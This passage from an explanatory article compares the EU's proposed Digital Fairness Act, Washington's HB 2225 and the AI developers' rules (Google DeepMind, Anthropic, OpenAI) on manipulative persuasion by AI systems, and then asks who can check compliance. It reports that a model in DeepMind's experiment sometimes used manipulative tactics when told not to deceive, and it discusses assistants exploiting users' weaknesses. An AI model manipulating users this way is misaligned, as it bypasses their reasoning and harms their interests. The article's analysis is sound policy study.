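The proposal would also let consumers turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as persistent prompts. Its definition of vulnerability is broader than the AI Act's and includes any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment, which might cover a divorce but probably not an ordinary tiring day. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalized advertising covers only minors and sensitive data.

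The Commission could investigate large cases itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. It estimates that more than 80 percent of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative tactics, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents.

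Washington State has taken a narrower approach. According to Jones Walker's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues* (2026), its governor signed HB 2225 in March 2026. The law targets "manipulative engagement techniques", such as chatbots that imitate romantic relationships with minors. It is aimed at systems that keep people talking, so it probably wouldn't apply to a message meant to get an adult to save. But it lets people sue companies without waiting for a regulator to act. Jones Walker adds that a chatbot that misleads users about its incentives may also draw the attention of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. That would be relevant to an assistant that doesn't reveal who pays for it.

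### What developers' rules allow

Google DeepMind distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the method used. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as open about its goals and based on facts and reasons that a person can scrutinize. Manipulation deliberately gets around her reasoning, for example by exploiting her biases or misrepresenting information. They treat nudging as related but distinct, because it changes how options are arranged. By this definition, the guilt-laden message is manipulation and the automatic transfer isn't, and her wish to save doesn't change either classification.

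The company published early results from this research in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Since September 2025 the framework has included a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold helps the company decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't govern individual conversations, such as what an assistant may say to one woman about her savings.

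Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses individual conversations. It tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback, so the woman could have Claude tell her plainly that she has missed three transfers and broken her own promise. It is less clear whether she could also ask for guilt-inducing messages on evenings when she is tired, because her request removes the secrecy but the method still depends on a weakness.

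Under Claude's constitution, a business that deploys Claude can restrict what it does but can't turn it against users, for instance by having it manipulate them against their interests through false urgency or threats. Even if a bank argued that pressing customers to save is in their interests, the constitution's general rule against exploiting weaknesses would still apply, so it is stricter here than the AI Act.

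OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, took a different starting point in its 2025 versions. They forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. If the woman asks for help with saving, the agenda is hers, so the assistant can remind and encourage her. The case is harder when a business has an agenda. The document ranks a business's instructions above a user's, within limits set by OpenAI, so a bank can have the assistant talk only about the bank's own accounts. That restriction can change the advice she gets without any manipulative message.

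The table compares the rules that bear most directly on the savings case.

| Rule | Means | Aim | User's request | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | A beneficial aim usually avoids the ban | Helps show that persuasion is lawful | Must be significant and likely |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces, and listed designs | Matters for some listed designs, such as shaming | Turns a default into a choice | No threshold of significant harm |
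| Google DeepMind's definition | Getting around a person's reasoning | Does not excuse the method | Not part of the definition | Always present in the process |
| Anthropic's constitution | Exploiting weaknesses or bypassing reasoning | Does not excuse the method | Allows blunt or harsh feedback | Not required |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Manipulation and concealment that serve the assistant's own agenda | Must not be the assistant's own | Makes the goal legitimate | Not required |

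### Who checks

National authorities enforce the AI Act case by case. They will find it easier to spot a toy that encourages dangerous challenges than an evening message that only one person has seen. That person doesn't know why the system chose the message and may not realize there is anything to report.

AI developers usually write their own rules, test their models against them and judge the results, and they can also change the rules. Google DeepMind was unusually open about its experiment, publishing its methods and some unflattering results, but its own staff ran the tests on its own model. Written rules also can't guarantee behavior. In the experiment, the model sometimes used manipulative tactics even when it was told not to deceive anyone.

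Outsiders can test some rules by posing as customers and asking an assistant to push them, or by deploying a model with instructions to pressure users. They can't test whether a bank's system times its messages for evenings when customers show signs of tiredness, because the system chooses the timing before it sends anything. Only records of the data the system had, the possible messages and their scores would settle this, so a regulator needs the power to demand those records to enforce any of these rules against adaptive steering.
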